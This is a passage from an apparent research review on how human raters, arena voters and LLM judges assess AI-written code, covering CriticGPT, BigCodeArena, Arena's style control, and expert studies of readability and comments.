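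McAleese and colleagues also rechecked answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, contractors who saw its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, second raters lowered the rating of "flawless" answers by a similar amount only 6% of the time. Part of that gap arises because the 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, but the gap also suggests that second raters working without critiques miss many of the same problems as the first.

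None of these results measures whether the reviewers noticed unclear code. The rating form may have discouraged them from mentioning it. Contractors who compared critiques had to mark whether each contained a "nitpick", and were instructed to favour critiques that avoided nitpicks. A complaint about a badly named variable could easily have counted as one.

### Voters who can run both programs

Arena voters used to judge code mostly by reading it. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public comparison site of the same name, built on Chatbot Arena's software, that runs the programs for them. A voter types a request, two anonymous models each write a program, and the site runs both in isolated environments. It shows the results only when both programs have finished, so that a faster model gains no advantage. The voter can click through a web page, play a game, or edit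 the code and run it again. The voter then chooses one of the models, a tie or "both bad", and can vote separately on qualities such as correctness, efficiency and maintainability.

Over five months in 2025, the site collected more than 14,000 conversations with ten models, from over 500 internet addresses. Most voters were members of the public, but Zhuo and colleagues also recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience and gave them detailed guidelines. They ranked the models using only 4,731 votes, from conversations that had at least two rounds and in which code ran.

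To check these votes, two programmers with more than five years of experience judged 470 of the conversations again. They had to run every program and could spend up to ten minutes on each comparison. They agreed with the original voters 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and with each other 83.2% of the time. Disagreements often arose because both programs ran and people had tried different things in them.

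*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough comparison for votes on plain text. Annotators judged coding conversations from Chatbot Arena, and their majority choice matched the original vote 70% of the time. Running the code may make votes easier to reproduce. But the 70% comes from only 30 examples, so it could easily be off by 15 percentage points, and the two sites attract different requests.

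### What execution results did for LLM judges

Zhuo and colleagues tested how execution results affect LLM judges. They gave 15 models pairs of programs that people had voted on, first with the code alone and then with the programs' output, error messages and screenshots as well. Each model had to predict which program the voter had chosen, if either.

Thirteen of the 15 judges were more accurate with the execution results. GPT-4o went from 54.6% to 63.8%, and the most accurate judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, went from 58.7% to 66.2%. The exceptions were two versions of InternVL3, the larger of which fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. Zhuo and colleagues attributed such drops to instability in how some models handle images together with text. The gains tended to be largest on tasks with visual output. Claude Sonnet 4 improved by 16.8 percentage points on diagrams but by only 5.9 on problem solving.

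Accuracy here means the LLM judges' agreement with voters who had seen the programs run, so higher accuracy with execution doesn't establish that the judges assessed the code better. If those voters chose the better-looking page, a judge with a screenshot would predict their votes better than one with only the source, whichever program had the better code. The experiment therefore shows that the votes depend heavily on what the programs do and how their output looks. Only the LLM judges worked both with and without the output, so we can't tell how many voters would have voted differently without it.

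BigCodeArena shows voters the running programs, and its ranking of models has a correlation of 0.68 with Chatbot Arena's ranking for coding, where 1 would mean the same order. Seeing the programs run may explain some of the difference, but the two sites also have different users and requests.

### What a voter sees on a rendered page

Annotators who can run a program may judge it without reading its code. BigCodeArena's voting screen shows the two running programs side by side, with their code below in collapsible blocks. Someone who asks for a travel website can compare the two pages and vote without looking at the code.

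Many of the site's requests are for programs that people can judge by running them. Web design accounts for 36% of requests, and games, creative coding and diagrams for another 27%. Zhuo and colleagues also recorded how people used the programs' interfaces. In 5,557 sessions, the interaction lasted 30 seconds or less 72% of the time and more than two minutes only 5.5% of the time. The recordings cover clicks, typing and scrolling in the running program, so they don't show how long anyone spent reading the code. Still, most of these interactions were much shorter than the 7.8 minutes that Liu's developers spent on each pair.

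In one recorded conversation, a user asks for an event planner, fills in the form and creates a test event to see whether it works. The user then calls the interface boring and asks for emojis, graphics and exciting colours. A model trained on votes cast for these reasons would learn to produce working forms and colourful pages. It would learn to write clear functions only if the preferred programs also happened to have them.

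Under the invented weights from the discount example, a rater who reads both working versions prefers the clear one 57% of the time. Suppose only one voter in five reads the code and the rest choose at random, because the two programs return the same totals. The clear version then wins about 51.5% of the votes. Distinguishing that from chance would take nearly 9,000 comparisons, compared with about 350 if every voter read the code. BigCodeArena's filtered set has 4,731 votes in total, and few of them compare programs that differ only in clarity.

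Even a voter who read all the code would have had little chance to reward good structure, because the site's standing instructions required the models to write each program in a single file. This makes no difference for a short script, but the maintainability of a larger program depends largely on how sensibly it is divided into parts.

Zhuo and colleagues used the same priorities in AutoCodeArena, an automatic version of the site in which an LLM judge replaces the voters. They instruct the judge to compare the execution results first and to inspect the code if those results don't decide the comparison. The judge is to give the most weight to appearance and ease of use for web pages, and to correctness and efficiency for problem solving. The priorities listed for the six kinds of task don't include readability or maintainability.

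### What readers notice

Reading has the opposite strengths. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, a study of larger programs, Szych and Schwerk (2026) had three models each make three attempts at a program that works out evolutionary trees from DNA. Only two of the nine programs ran without repairs, and none passed more than five of the seven tests. Yet SonarQube, a tool that checks source code against a list of rules, gave all nine its top grade for maintainability, including one that passed no tests.

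Szych and Schwerk then asked volunteer developers to review one program from each model as a pull request, the usual way programmers submit changes for a colleague's approval. The developers rated their agreement with 14 statements, for instance that names reflected their purpose, that comments helped, and that the functions would be easy to modify. The researchers ran and tested the programs themselves. They report that the reviews brought out many points that tests alone would have missed, especially about whether the code was ready for real use. However, the volunteers had a form that directed them to names and structure, which a rater asked only about overall quality might not have checked.

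Mokhova and colleagues directed their annotators' attention even more firmly. The annotators read the problem, two short solutions, and a note on how the solutions differed, such as in the amount of commenting. Because the note pointed out the difference, the results show what people prefer once they have noticed it, but not how often an ordinary annotator would notice it.

Raters also tend to read code when it is short and they are about to use it. Mittal and colleagues examined choices from Copilot Arena, a code editor extension that offers working developers two completions and inserts the one they pick. The developers choose before the code is in their file, so they have to judge it by reading. Compared with LLM judges, they gave more weight to explicit, clear code and less to whether the code's function and logic fitted. The median completion was about a fiftieth of the length of the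 median chat answer, so developers could realistically read all of it. Raters have far more opportunity to skim a long chat answer.

### What commercial annotators probably did

There is little public evidence on whether paid annotators ran the code they rated. McAleese and colleagues report that contractors from ChatGPT's training pool could run code when they wrote critiques, but they don't describe how those contractors worked when they were only ranking answers, which takes less effort. The published accounts from Meta and NVIDIA also don't establish whether annotators ran the programs they compared.

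Cost is one reason to doubt that annotators always ran the code. Liu and colleagues estimate that paying three developers to compare one pair of programs costs $6.10, even at California's minimum wage. With three annotators per pair, NVIDIA's 8,857 code comparisons would take about 3,500 hours at the pace of Liu's developers, and about 22,000 hours at the pace of OpenAI's reviewers. Some programs are also hard to run because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the code may be incomplete, or may need particular hardware or exact versions of other software.

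The most plausible guess is that commercial annotators ran short, self-contained programs some of the time and judged the rest by reading, less carefully than the developers in these studies did. Readability would then have had more chance to affect ratings than it does with BigCodeArena's rendered pages, but annotators would also have been more likely to miss bugs and to be swayed by whatever else on the screen made an answer look good.

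## How explanations, confidence and formatting affect ratings

A chat answer to a programming question usually includes an explanation along with the code. A rater can see at a glance that the explanation is polite, confident and well laid out, but checking the code can take several minutes. Evidence from programmers, crowdworkers and arena voters suggests that presentation sometimes decides comparisons that the code ought to decide.

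### ChatGPT against Stack Overflow

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave the free version of ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. They checked its answers sentence by sentence against the accepted human answers and other references. They found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers and redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material in 77%. The faulty code seldom looked broken, since only 2% of the code errors were in syntax, while 48% were in the logic.

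ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and current models make far fewer mistakes of this kind, so the error rate is out of date. How programmers responded to well-written but wrong answers is more relevant today.

Twelve people with programming backgrounds, eleven of them students, compared ChatGPT's answers with the human ones. Both answers appeared in the same fonts and code formatting. Participants could run code and search the web, except Stack Overflow, and all twelve tried code from at least one answer. They had 20 minutes for up to eight questions and completed about five each.

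Participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35%. They failed to notice the error in 39% of incorrect answers. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong.

ChatGPT had got five of the eight questions wrong, so someone who chose among its answers without regard for correctness would have picked a wrong one about 62% of the time. With only about 20 such choices, the gap between 62% and the observed 77% could be chance. Still, these numbers give no sign that ChatGPT's correct answers were chosen more often than its incorrect ones.

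In interviews, ten of the twelve participants named correctness as a main reason for their preferences. Seven said they had missed errors because ChatGPT's answers were comprehensive and easy to read, and seemed to explain their logic well. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between knowing a topic and spotting errors in answers about it. Four participants liked ChatGPT's polite, structured language, while two preferred the casual style of the human answers. One participant said of ChatGPT, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something".

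So the participants cared about correctness and could test for it, but often missed errors. We can't tell from the study how much of this was due to the writing, because each pair differed in both code and text, and people are not always right about what persuaded them. To isolate the effect of the writing, an experiment would have to change only the text and keep the code the same.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

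Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, came closer to doing this, though with crowdworkers and without any code. Their models summarised news, described products and wrote how-to guides. The researchers used a hidden instruction to make the models answer either cautiously, as if they didn't know the topic, or authoritatively, as if they did. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, another gave overall scores, and a third rated how assertive each answer was. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

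The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, though some of that correlation may exist because good answers sound more confident. The instructions also changed more than tone. The instruction to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the comparison, but the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims.

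To check that crowdworkers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues included answers that a model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers rightly marked these down for relevance, but also for factual accuracy, which they had been told to judge regardless of the request. This finding matters just as much for code. The researchers suspect that people form a first impression of an answer and let it affect every other judgement.

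If the same happens with programs, a rater who enjoys the explanation will also score the code as clearer. Zhuo and colleagues let voters judge maintainability on its own, but asking about clarity separately in this way might not remove the effect. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Scoring several qualities separately made LLM judges noticeably better, particularly on accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' ratings.

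### Style control on Arena

Arena has far more data than any of these studies, and since 2024 it has tried to estimate how much of a model's rating comes from presentation. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group that launched Chatbot Arena, describes the method, called style control.

The ordinary leaderboard gives every model a strength $\beta$ and fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Style control adds a term for each way in which the two answers differ in style:

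$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right)$$

Here $f_{k,A}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in answer A. The features are the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so a 20-token gap counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02 before normalising) than between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33). The regression fits the strengths and the style coefficients $\gamma$ together, so each strength estimates how the model would do if the two answers matched on all four features.

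Chen, Chiang and colleagues (April 2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, later repeated the analysis on Arena with tone and emojis added. The coefficients were similar:

| Regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, all four features | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| 2024, formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| 2025, with tone and emojis added | 0.238 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.014 |

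Length matters most by far. Assuming the features are normalised by standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 56% of otherwise even contests. The same increase in lists raises the win rate by less than a percentage point. In the discount example, the invented weight for readability gave the clear function almost the same advantage as the longer answer has here, a 57% win rate.

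These coefficients come from votes on every kind of request. Neither post gives separate coefficients for coding, which may well differ. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), style affects votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. When Arena noticed this in August 2025, it switched the default ranking on its new search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, without style control.

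The coefficients also don't show what voters would do if only the style changed. When the regression leaves out length, the coefficient for lists more than triples. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the coefficient for lists then includes some of the effect of length. In the same way, the coefficient for length can include the effect of anything that tends to come with it, such as better reasoning or more complete code. LMSYS warned about this and said it hoped to run randomised trials.

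Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time in the raw votes, but tone had little effect once Chen and colleagues controlled for length, formatting and the strength of the models. The coefficients were then 0.03 for a very positive tone and −0.03 for a neutral one. Emojis had practically no effect.

Data from a second platform look much the same. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built from the votes of registered users of the company's chat application, who occasionally compare two answers mid-conversation. Only 12.4% of the prompts were about coding. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. Users also preferred richer formatting and answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people associate a longer wait with a more thorough answer, but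 acknowledges that the regression may have missed the real cause. Few people enjoy waiting, so the loading-time result is a good reason not to treat any of these coefficients as a direct measure of what users like.

An answer's position on the screen can also affect its rating. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats, and found that the answer on the left had an advantage. It corrected for this by adding another term to the regression.

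### Coding ratings before and after the adjustment

Arena does publish coding ratings with and without style control. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-IF*, list both for 30 models as of 18 September 2025. Here are five of them:

| Model | Without style control | With style control | Rank among the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1468 | 1470 | 1st → 2nd |
| GPT-5 | 1440 | 1467 | 2nd → 3rd |
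| Claude 4 Opus | 1430 | 1481 | 5th → 1st |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1422 | 1419 | 6th → 16th |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1337 | 1418 | 22nd → 17th |

On this scale, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. Without style control, Claude 3.5 Sonnet trails Gemini 2.5 Flash by 85 points, so it should win about 38% of their coding comparisons. With style control, the two are tied, so each should win half. Length and formatting therefore shift the expected win rate for this pair by about 12 percentage points, more than the invented readability weight did in the discount example. The shift is smaller for most pairs of models.

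The shift is evidence that presentation sways coding votes, but it has two weaknesses. First, Arena's coding category included some prompts that only looked like code, such as text in Markdown (a simple formatting notation), until Arena removed them in October 2025. Second, and more seriously, the length measure covers the whole answer, including the program. A model writes longer programs when it handles more edge cases or spells things out. The clear discount function is more than three times as long as the dense one. If voters liked it for its clarity, a regression that measures length but not clarity would attribute some of that preference to length. Style control can therefore remove a real preference for readable code along with the effects of presentation.

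### Following instructions about style

Zhong and colleagues wanted to know what coding votes reflect besides whether the code works. Both the first version of their paper, titled *Vibe Checker*, and the current one propose that the missing factor is how well a model follows instructions about matters other than function. The researchers collected 30 such instructions, each with an automatic pass-or-fail check. Nine concern coding style, such as keeping lines under a set length; nine concern logic, such as limiting the number of branches in a function; six concern documentation; and the rest cover error handling and the choice of libraries.

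They added these instructions to two existing sets of programming problems, one of practical tasks and one of contest puzzles, and tested 31 models. They gave each model one score for passing the original tests and another for following an added instruction, then compared the scores with the models' coding ratings on Arena, which are based on more than 800,000 votes.

Zhong and colleagues' published scores for the practical tasks show that, across the 30 models with ratings, the style-controlled rating has a correlation of about 0.66 with passing tests and 0.70 with following instructions. A blend with 40% of the weight on instructions reaches about 0.75. When Zhong and colleagues compared the models' rankings instead of their scores, the best blend put 70% of the weight on instructions, and the correlation for instructions alone was more than 0.1 higher than for tests alone. For contest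 puzzles, passing tests predicted ratings better than following instructions did.

Models that are better at following instructions to write short lines or few branches also tend to be more popular with voters (the correlation is about 0.63). This result compares models rather than individual votes, so it doesn't show that voters chose code for those qualities. Both scores may partly measure general ability. The voters also wrote their own prompts, and most of them probably never asked for short lines or few branches.

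The instruction score also combines instructions about code with instructions about text outside it, which include some of the documentation instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-highest coding rating of all, yet it followed only 52% of the documentation instructions on the practical tasks, the lowest share among the seven leading models for which the paper gives a breakdown. Perhaps voters don't care much about documentation, or perhaps Gemini's other strengths made up for its weakness there. A test of whether voters like readable code would need to score text, comments and code separately.

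### Prose, comments and clear code

The prose around a program, the comments inside it and the clarity of the code itself can all make an answer easier to follow, so they are easy to confuse. After the vote, the prose usually stays in the chat window, while the comments go into the project with the code and somebody has to keep them up to date. The next programmer has to work with the code's names and structure.

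Here is the dense discount function again, with a comment:

```python
# Take 10% off orders of 100 or more
def order_total(p): return sum(p)*(1-.1*(sum(p)>=100))
```

The comment is useful because a programmer can learn what the function does without working through the arithmetic. But the code itself is no clearer, and anyone who has to change it still needs to work out how the comparison switches the discount on. If the shop raises the discount to 15% and someone changes `.1` to `.15` without updating the comment, the comment becomes false. In the clear version, the name `DISCOUNT_RATE` gives much of the same information and stays true whatever the rate is.

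People can also prefer shorter explanations but more comments in the code. Mittal and colleagues found that people in coding chats prefer shorter explanations, while LLM judges prefer longer ones. In one of their editing examples, though, the developer chose the version with more comments.

Some invented numbers show how a taste for comments can pass for a taste for clear code. Suppose raters don't care about clarity at all. They care only about comments, which have a weight of 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Suppose also that careful models write both clear code and comments, so that 80% of clear programs have comments but only 40% of dense ones do. When raters compare a clear program with a dense one, there are three possibilities:

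| Which program has comments | Share of pairs | Clear program wins |
|---|---|---|
| Only the clear one | 48% | 73% |
| Only the dense one | 8% | 27% |
| Both or neither | 44% | 50% |

Overall, the clear program wins 59% of the time, slightly more than the 57% in the discount example, where raters did value clarity. Readers can't tell the two cases apart from the win rate alone. They need the last row of the table, where the programs match on comments and the clear program's advantage disappears.

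Arena's style control wouldn't settle the matter, because it doesn't count comments except as part of the answer's length.

### When presentation is worth paying for

Some of these preferences are reasonable. Someone learning to program may want the explanation more than the code, so the participant who felt that ChatGPT was trying to teach had a good reason to like it. Useful comments also help the next programmer who works on the code. Long answers sometimes win because they cover a case that the short ones missed. If a chat assistant is meant to help the person who asked, preference training that improves its explanations is working as intended.

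This is a good defence of the ratings as a measure of helpfulness, but a weaker one of them as a measure of readable or maintainable code, because an explanation that stays in the chat can't help someone who opens the file later. Presentation can also persuade without informing. In a separate comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers, Kabir and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers were worded more confidently than the human answers, but the human answers more often included warnings about side effects. Those warnings are more useful than confident wording to a programmer about to paste in the code.

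The most direct way to separate these effects is a controlled experiment. A researcher would write eight versions of one working program, covering every combination of clear or dense code, comments or no comments, and a long or short explanation. Raters would compare random pairs, and the researcher would fit the same kind of regression that Arena uses. Clarity would vary independently of comments, so the regression could separate their effects. A positive coefficient for clear code would be a readability signal in the strict sense. It would be wise to keep some pairs in which the dense code has the better explanation, because raters who choose the clear code in those pairs have to accept a worse explanation.

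In a cheaper version, researchers could take pairs that people have already compared, remove the explanations and comments, and ask new raters to choose again. Liu et al. and McAleese et al. also removed such material, but to study how well people spot flaws, not whether they like clear code. If the preference remains, something in the code must account for at least part of it. If it disappears, the original raters were probably responding to the removed text, although removing a helpful comment could also make good code harder to appreciate.

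Neither experiment would show whether the comments and explanations were useful. To find out, researchers would have to give people a task, such as raising the discount threshold or finding the bug in the version with `>`, and measure their speed and accuracy. Useful comments should make people faster or more accurate. If comments raised ratings without doing either, they would only be impressing raters. A confident explanation could even lower performance by discouraging people from checking the code. Researchers could also replace good comments with equally long ones that merely restate the code. If the ratings barely changed, raters would be rewarding the look of a well-documented program.

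## What developers prefer when both programs work

In a partial test of whether people prefer readable code, Mokhova and colleagues collected 2,944 pairs of Python programs without accompanying explanations. The programs in each pair solve the same problem and differ mainly in one respect: the number of comments, the division into functions (modularity), how fast running time and memory use grow with the input (complexity), or readability. Any preference for readability should be detectable in people's choices between these programs.

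### Seventy-three experts and four kinds of difference

The researchers used Prolific, a site that supplies research participants, to recruit 73 people with a background in software engineering and a computer science degree. Each first had to pass a test on eight pairs of programs without a mistake, for instance by picking out the program with more comments. The test covered commenting, modularity and complexity, but not readability.

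The experts saw each pair with a note on how the programs differed, such as "minimal" against "extensive" commenting, and rated which one they would most likely choose in their daily work, from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B). The scale has no midpoint, so they could not rate the programs as equal. Three experts rated every pair.

For commenting and modularity, the researchers started from human-written programs with few comments or no separate functions. They had a small model, CodeGemma-7B, rewrite each program with many comments or with separate functions, and checked the results by hand. In the commenting pairs, the share of lines with comments differed by 26 percentage points on average. When they ran the original and rewritten programs, about 14% of the error outputs didn't match, which they traced to random test values and small formatting differences. For complexity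 and readability, both programs in each pair came from public collections of human-written algorithms.

The readability pairs matter most for this question, but they are also the most confounded. The researchers scored readability with a formula based on surface features such as the number of comments, the average line length and the number of loops. They kept pairs in which the more readable program was also the less complex one, so an expert who preferred that program may have liked its clear code, its comments or its simpler algorithm.

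The experts also worked fast. In a pilot, people took about 40 seconds per pair, whereas Liu's developers took 7.8 minutes. At that speed, some experts may have based their ratings more on the note than on the code, since someone who dislikes heavy commenting can answer as soon as they see the word "extensive". Their answer would be sincere, but a poor guide to which of two unlabelled programs they would pick.

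### How far the experts agreed

On the Fibonacci pair, one expert gave a 5, a strong preference for the heavily commented version, and the other two gave a 1. Mokhova and colleagues measure disagreement as the average difference between two experts' ratings of the same pair. With ratings $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, that is

$$a = \frac{|h_1-h_2| + |h_1-h_3| + |h_2-h_3|}{3}$$

which for the Fibonacci pair gives (4 + 4 + 0)/3, or about 2.7. Here are the averages over all the pairs:

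| Difference between the programs | Pairs | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Commenting | 765 | 1.93 |
| Modularity | 706 | 1.81 |
| Complexity | 1,030 | 1.67 |
| Readability | 442 | 1.49 |

Two experts rating the same commenting pair on the six-point scale differed by about as much as two rolls of a fair die. Two such rolls differ by 35/18, or about 1.94, on average.

The experts could disagree this much even if each had a consistent taste. If half of them always gave a 5 to the heavily commented program and the other half always gave it a 1, the average disagreement would be 2.0. A reward model trained on all their ratings would learn almost nothing about comments, because the two groups' ratings would cancel out. In a survey of 25 other programmers, Mokhova and colleagues found that company and project requirements influence all four qualities, so the same person might rate the same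 program differently at different jobs.

Readability has the lowest disagreement of the four, but low disagreement can come from experts avoiding the extreme ratings as well as from shared taste. If the experts ignored the programs and chose the six answers at random, with probabilities of 7%, 17%, 26%, 26%, 17% and 7%, their average disagreement would also be 1.49. An agreement coefficient such as Cohen's kappa would correct for this, but Mokhova and colleagues deliberately avoid such coefficients because they regard these preferences as subjective.

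A comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives better evidence that the experts' readability ratings were more than noise. Claude rated the same pairs without access to the experts' answers. Its ratings had a rank correlation with theirs of 0.32 on the readability pairs and 0.45 across all four kinds of difference, which suggests that something in the programs influenced both.

A correlation doesn't show whether Claude and the experts both liked readable code or both disliked it, though. Mokhova and colleagues tabulate how widely the ratings spread, but not the share of experts who chose the more readable program. A reward model would depend most on that share. The researchers have released the ratings, so others can calculate it.

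### Reasons in the experts' own words

Some experts mentioned clarity in their written reasons. Mokhova and colleagues collected reasons from 26 experts, but only for slight preferences (ratings of 2 or 3). They print five complexity pairs in full, chosen from cases where at least one expert disagreed with GPT-5 mini.

In one pair, both programs find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One uses the plain version of Euclid's algorithm, and the other also computes extra coefficients. All three experts preferred the plain version, and one explained that "clarity and simplicity are usually preferable" in daily work when people need only the divisor. In another pair, an expert slightly preferred the program labelled as more computationally complex because its comments were more precise.

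Across the five pairs, 10 of the 15 ratings favoured the program with that label. Two of three experts preferred bubble sort, a simple method that becomes very slow on long lists, to merge sort. These examples aren't a random sample, but they show that some experts will give up speed for a program that is easier to follow. Experts also weighed comments when the note they saw was about efficiency, so a preference on one of the four differences doesn't always come from that difference.

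Language models may not be good substitutes for these experts. Mokhova and colleagues asked 13 models to choose between two options described in words, such as more or fewer comments, and then between two programs with those properties. When the choices came in separate sessions, GPT-5 mini picked the program that matched its verbal choice only 25% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27%. Some smaller models looked consistent 90% of the time or more, but only because they kept choosing the same letter, even when the researchers swapped the order of the options.

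Most of the models also gave extreme ratings, while the experts' ratings were more spread out. GPT-5 mini came closest to the experts' overall distribution but often rated individual pairs differently. A team that replaced experts with one of the more extreme models would record mild preferences as strong ones, and filters like Meta's would keep many pairs that they would have dropped with human labels.

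### When the question is about readability itself

In a smaller study, *FunPRM*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked people directly about readability. The paper presents a method for picking the best of several generated programs. Its prompt tells the model to put separate operations into separate functions and to start each function with a docstring, a comment describing it. The team sampled 100 programming problems that both this method and the unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, had solved correctly. For each problem, three graduate-level computer science researchers independently chose the more readable program, and they consistently preferred the modular ones.

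They also compared programs for 100 problems that both methods had got wrong, this time on which program would be easier to reuse and fix. This criterion is close to maintainability, and the modular programs were preferred again.

Programmers can recognise code they consider more readable, and their choices agree, so a readability signal would have some basis. But the study doesn't establish how much they would care about readability if nobody had mentioned it. It also can't separate the effect of the functions from that of the docstrings, because the prompt asked for both.

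Mokhova, by contrast, asked experts which program in each modularity pair they would use, and their ratings agreed barely more than random ratings would. Perhaps programmers broadly agree that modular code reads better but disagree about whether a short script needs it. People giving preference ratings also make an overall choice, so their task is more like the one Mokhova set.

### Do readability ratings predict understanding?

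Buse and Weimer's students give an idea of how many raters it takes to measure readability well. A typical student's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the group average. If that average is close to the true consensus and the students' errors are independent, two students' scores correlate at about $0.55^2$, or 0.30. The average of $k$ students then correlates with the consensus at

$$\sqrt{\frac{k \times 0.30}{1 + (k-1) \times 0.30}}$$

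For three students this gives 0.75, so three raters per program, a common number in the studies above, would recover much of the shared judgement about readability. Annotators who give an overall preference would probably recover less of it.

Even a reliable rating might not predict how well people understand the code. In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, Simone Scalabrino and colleagues tested 121 measures of code, documentation and developer experience against how well developers had understood pieces of code. None of the measures captured understanding well, including readability measures that researchers had fitted to people's ratings. Fitted measures only approximate the ratings, so the study didn't test the ratings directly. It still suggests that readable code, like the `getCookie(url)` call, isn't always easy to understand.

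Buse and Weimer found a more hopeful result: their automatic measure, fitted to the students' scores, correlated with how often code changed and with reports of defects. Large projects differ in many ways that could produce such a correlation, so it doesn't prove that clearer code would have prevented the defects. Given both studies, readability ratings are a plausible but weak guide to maintainability. A reward model that reproduced the ratings perfectly would still reward some code that is pleasant to look at but no easier to maintain.

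### Choices made while working

Mittal and colleagues study choices that people made for their own purposes, without being told what to look for. They took about 500 choices from each of three settings. In the first, working developers picked one of two completions in Copilot Arena. In the second, working developers highlighted some code, described a change, and picked one of two edits. In the third, arena voters compared chat answers.

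These choices are more natural than Mokhova's, but less controlled. Nothing guarantees that both programs worked, so a developer may have picked the clearer one because the other was broken.

The researchers use a method called TRACE to try to work out which qualities drove the choices. GPT-4o reads batches of pairs and lists how the answers differ. The researchers combine this list with reasons that three engineers wrote for their own choices to get ten qualities for each setting. GPT-5.1 then decides which answer in each pair better satisfies each quality. It judges every pair in both orders, and if its verdict changes with the order, the researchers count the two answers as equal on that quality.

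If $x_i$ is 1 when answer A is better on quality $i$, −1 when B is better and 0 when they are equal, the model of people's choices is

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \beta_i x_i\Big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a score built from named qualities, much like the weighted sum in the discount example. A positive $\beta$ for clarity would be evidence of a readability signal, as long as GPT-5.1 rates the other qualities accurately. This is hard to do for correctness, which it has to rate from the text.

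The meaning of clarity also varies between settings. For completions, "Explicitness and Clarity" is close to readability in the strict sense. The researchers' example contrasts `user_count = len(users)` with `uc = len(u)`. For edits, the same label also covers documentation, and the example adds a comment. For chat, the nearest quality is "Code Explanation and Clarity", which rewards detailed explanations and so is mostly about presentation.

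### How well other people could predict the choices

Three engineers rejudged 30 pairs from each setting without knowing the original choice. The table compares their majority verdict with that choice and also includes the most accurate LLM judge the researchers tested. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the 30 pairs.

| Setting | Engineers matched the choice | Range | Best LLM judge |
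|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 83.3% | 66–93% | 60.8% |
| Edits | 66.7% | 49–81% | 50.8% |
| Chat | 70.0% | 52–83% | 57.6% |

The engineers clearly shared much of the original developers' judgement on completions, but their agreement on edits could be no better than chance. Some of that uncertainty is due to the small sample, and some probably reflects real differences in taste, like those among Liu's developers on pairs with no right answer.

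The LLM judges did worse than the engineers in every setting, partly because many of them changed their verdict when the answers swapped places. Even when Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same verdict in both orders, it matched 68% of developers' choices on completions and only 54% on edits. Adding to the judges' instructions the qualities they had misweighted didn't improve their accuracy.

### What TRACE found about clarity

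Mittal and colleagues fitted separate weights for the people and for each judge, and they report the gaps between the people's weights and each judge's. The judges undervalued clarity in completions. In one example, a developer chose the completion that spelled out the first step of a calculation, while five of eight judges chose the one that left it implicit.

Many of the judge models gave clarity less weight than developers did, but not all. For edits, DeepSeek-R1's weight for clarity was 0.53 below the developers' weight, and Llama 3.1 70B's was 0.43 below it. The weight for Skywork Critic, a model trained specifically to judge answers, was 0.49 above the developers'.

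These gaps don't show how much the developers valued clarity. If they gave it a weight of 0.3, as in the discount example, they would choose the clearer of two otherwise equal edits 57% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 would choose it 44% of the time and Skywork Critic 69%. But the gaps could be exactly the same if the developers' weight were zero, and then there would be no readability signal. Mittal and colleagues think that developers treat edits as a chance to improve the code and value clearer structure, and the gaps are consistent with this but don't establish it.

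Skywork Critic was the only judge whose weighting of structure differed significantly from people's in edits and chat. It gave modularity 0.35 more weight than developers did in edits and 0.24 more than arena voters did in chat. No judge differed significantly from people on conciseness in either setting. People and judges may have weighed it similarly, or the samples may have been too small to show a difference.

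The researchers report that, in chat, arena voters penalised detailed explanations and rewarded answers that showed knowledge of the specific problem. Four judges, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o, gave explanations significantly more weight than the voters did, by about 0.3 each.

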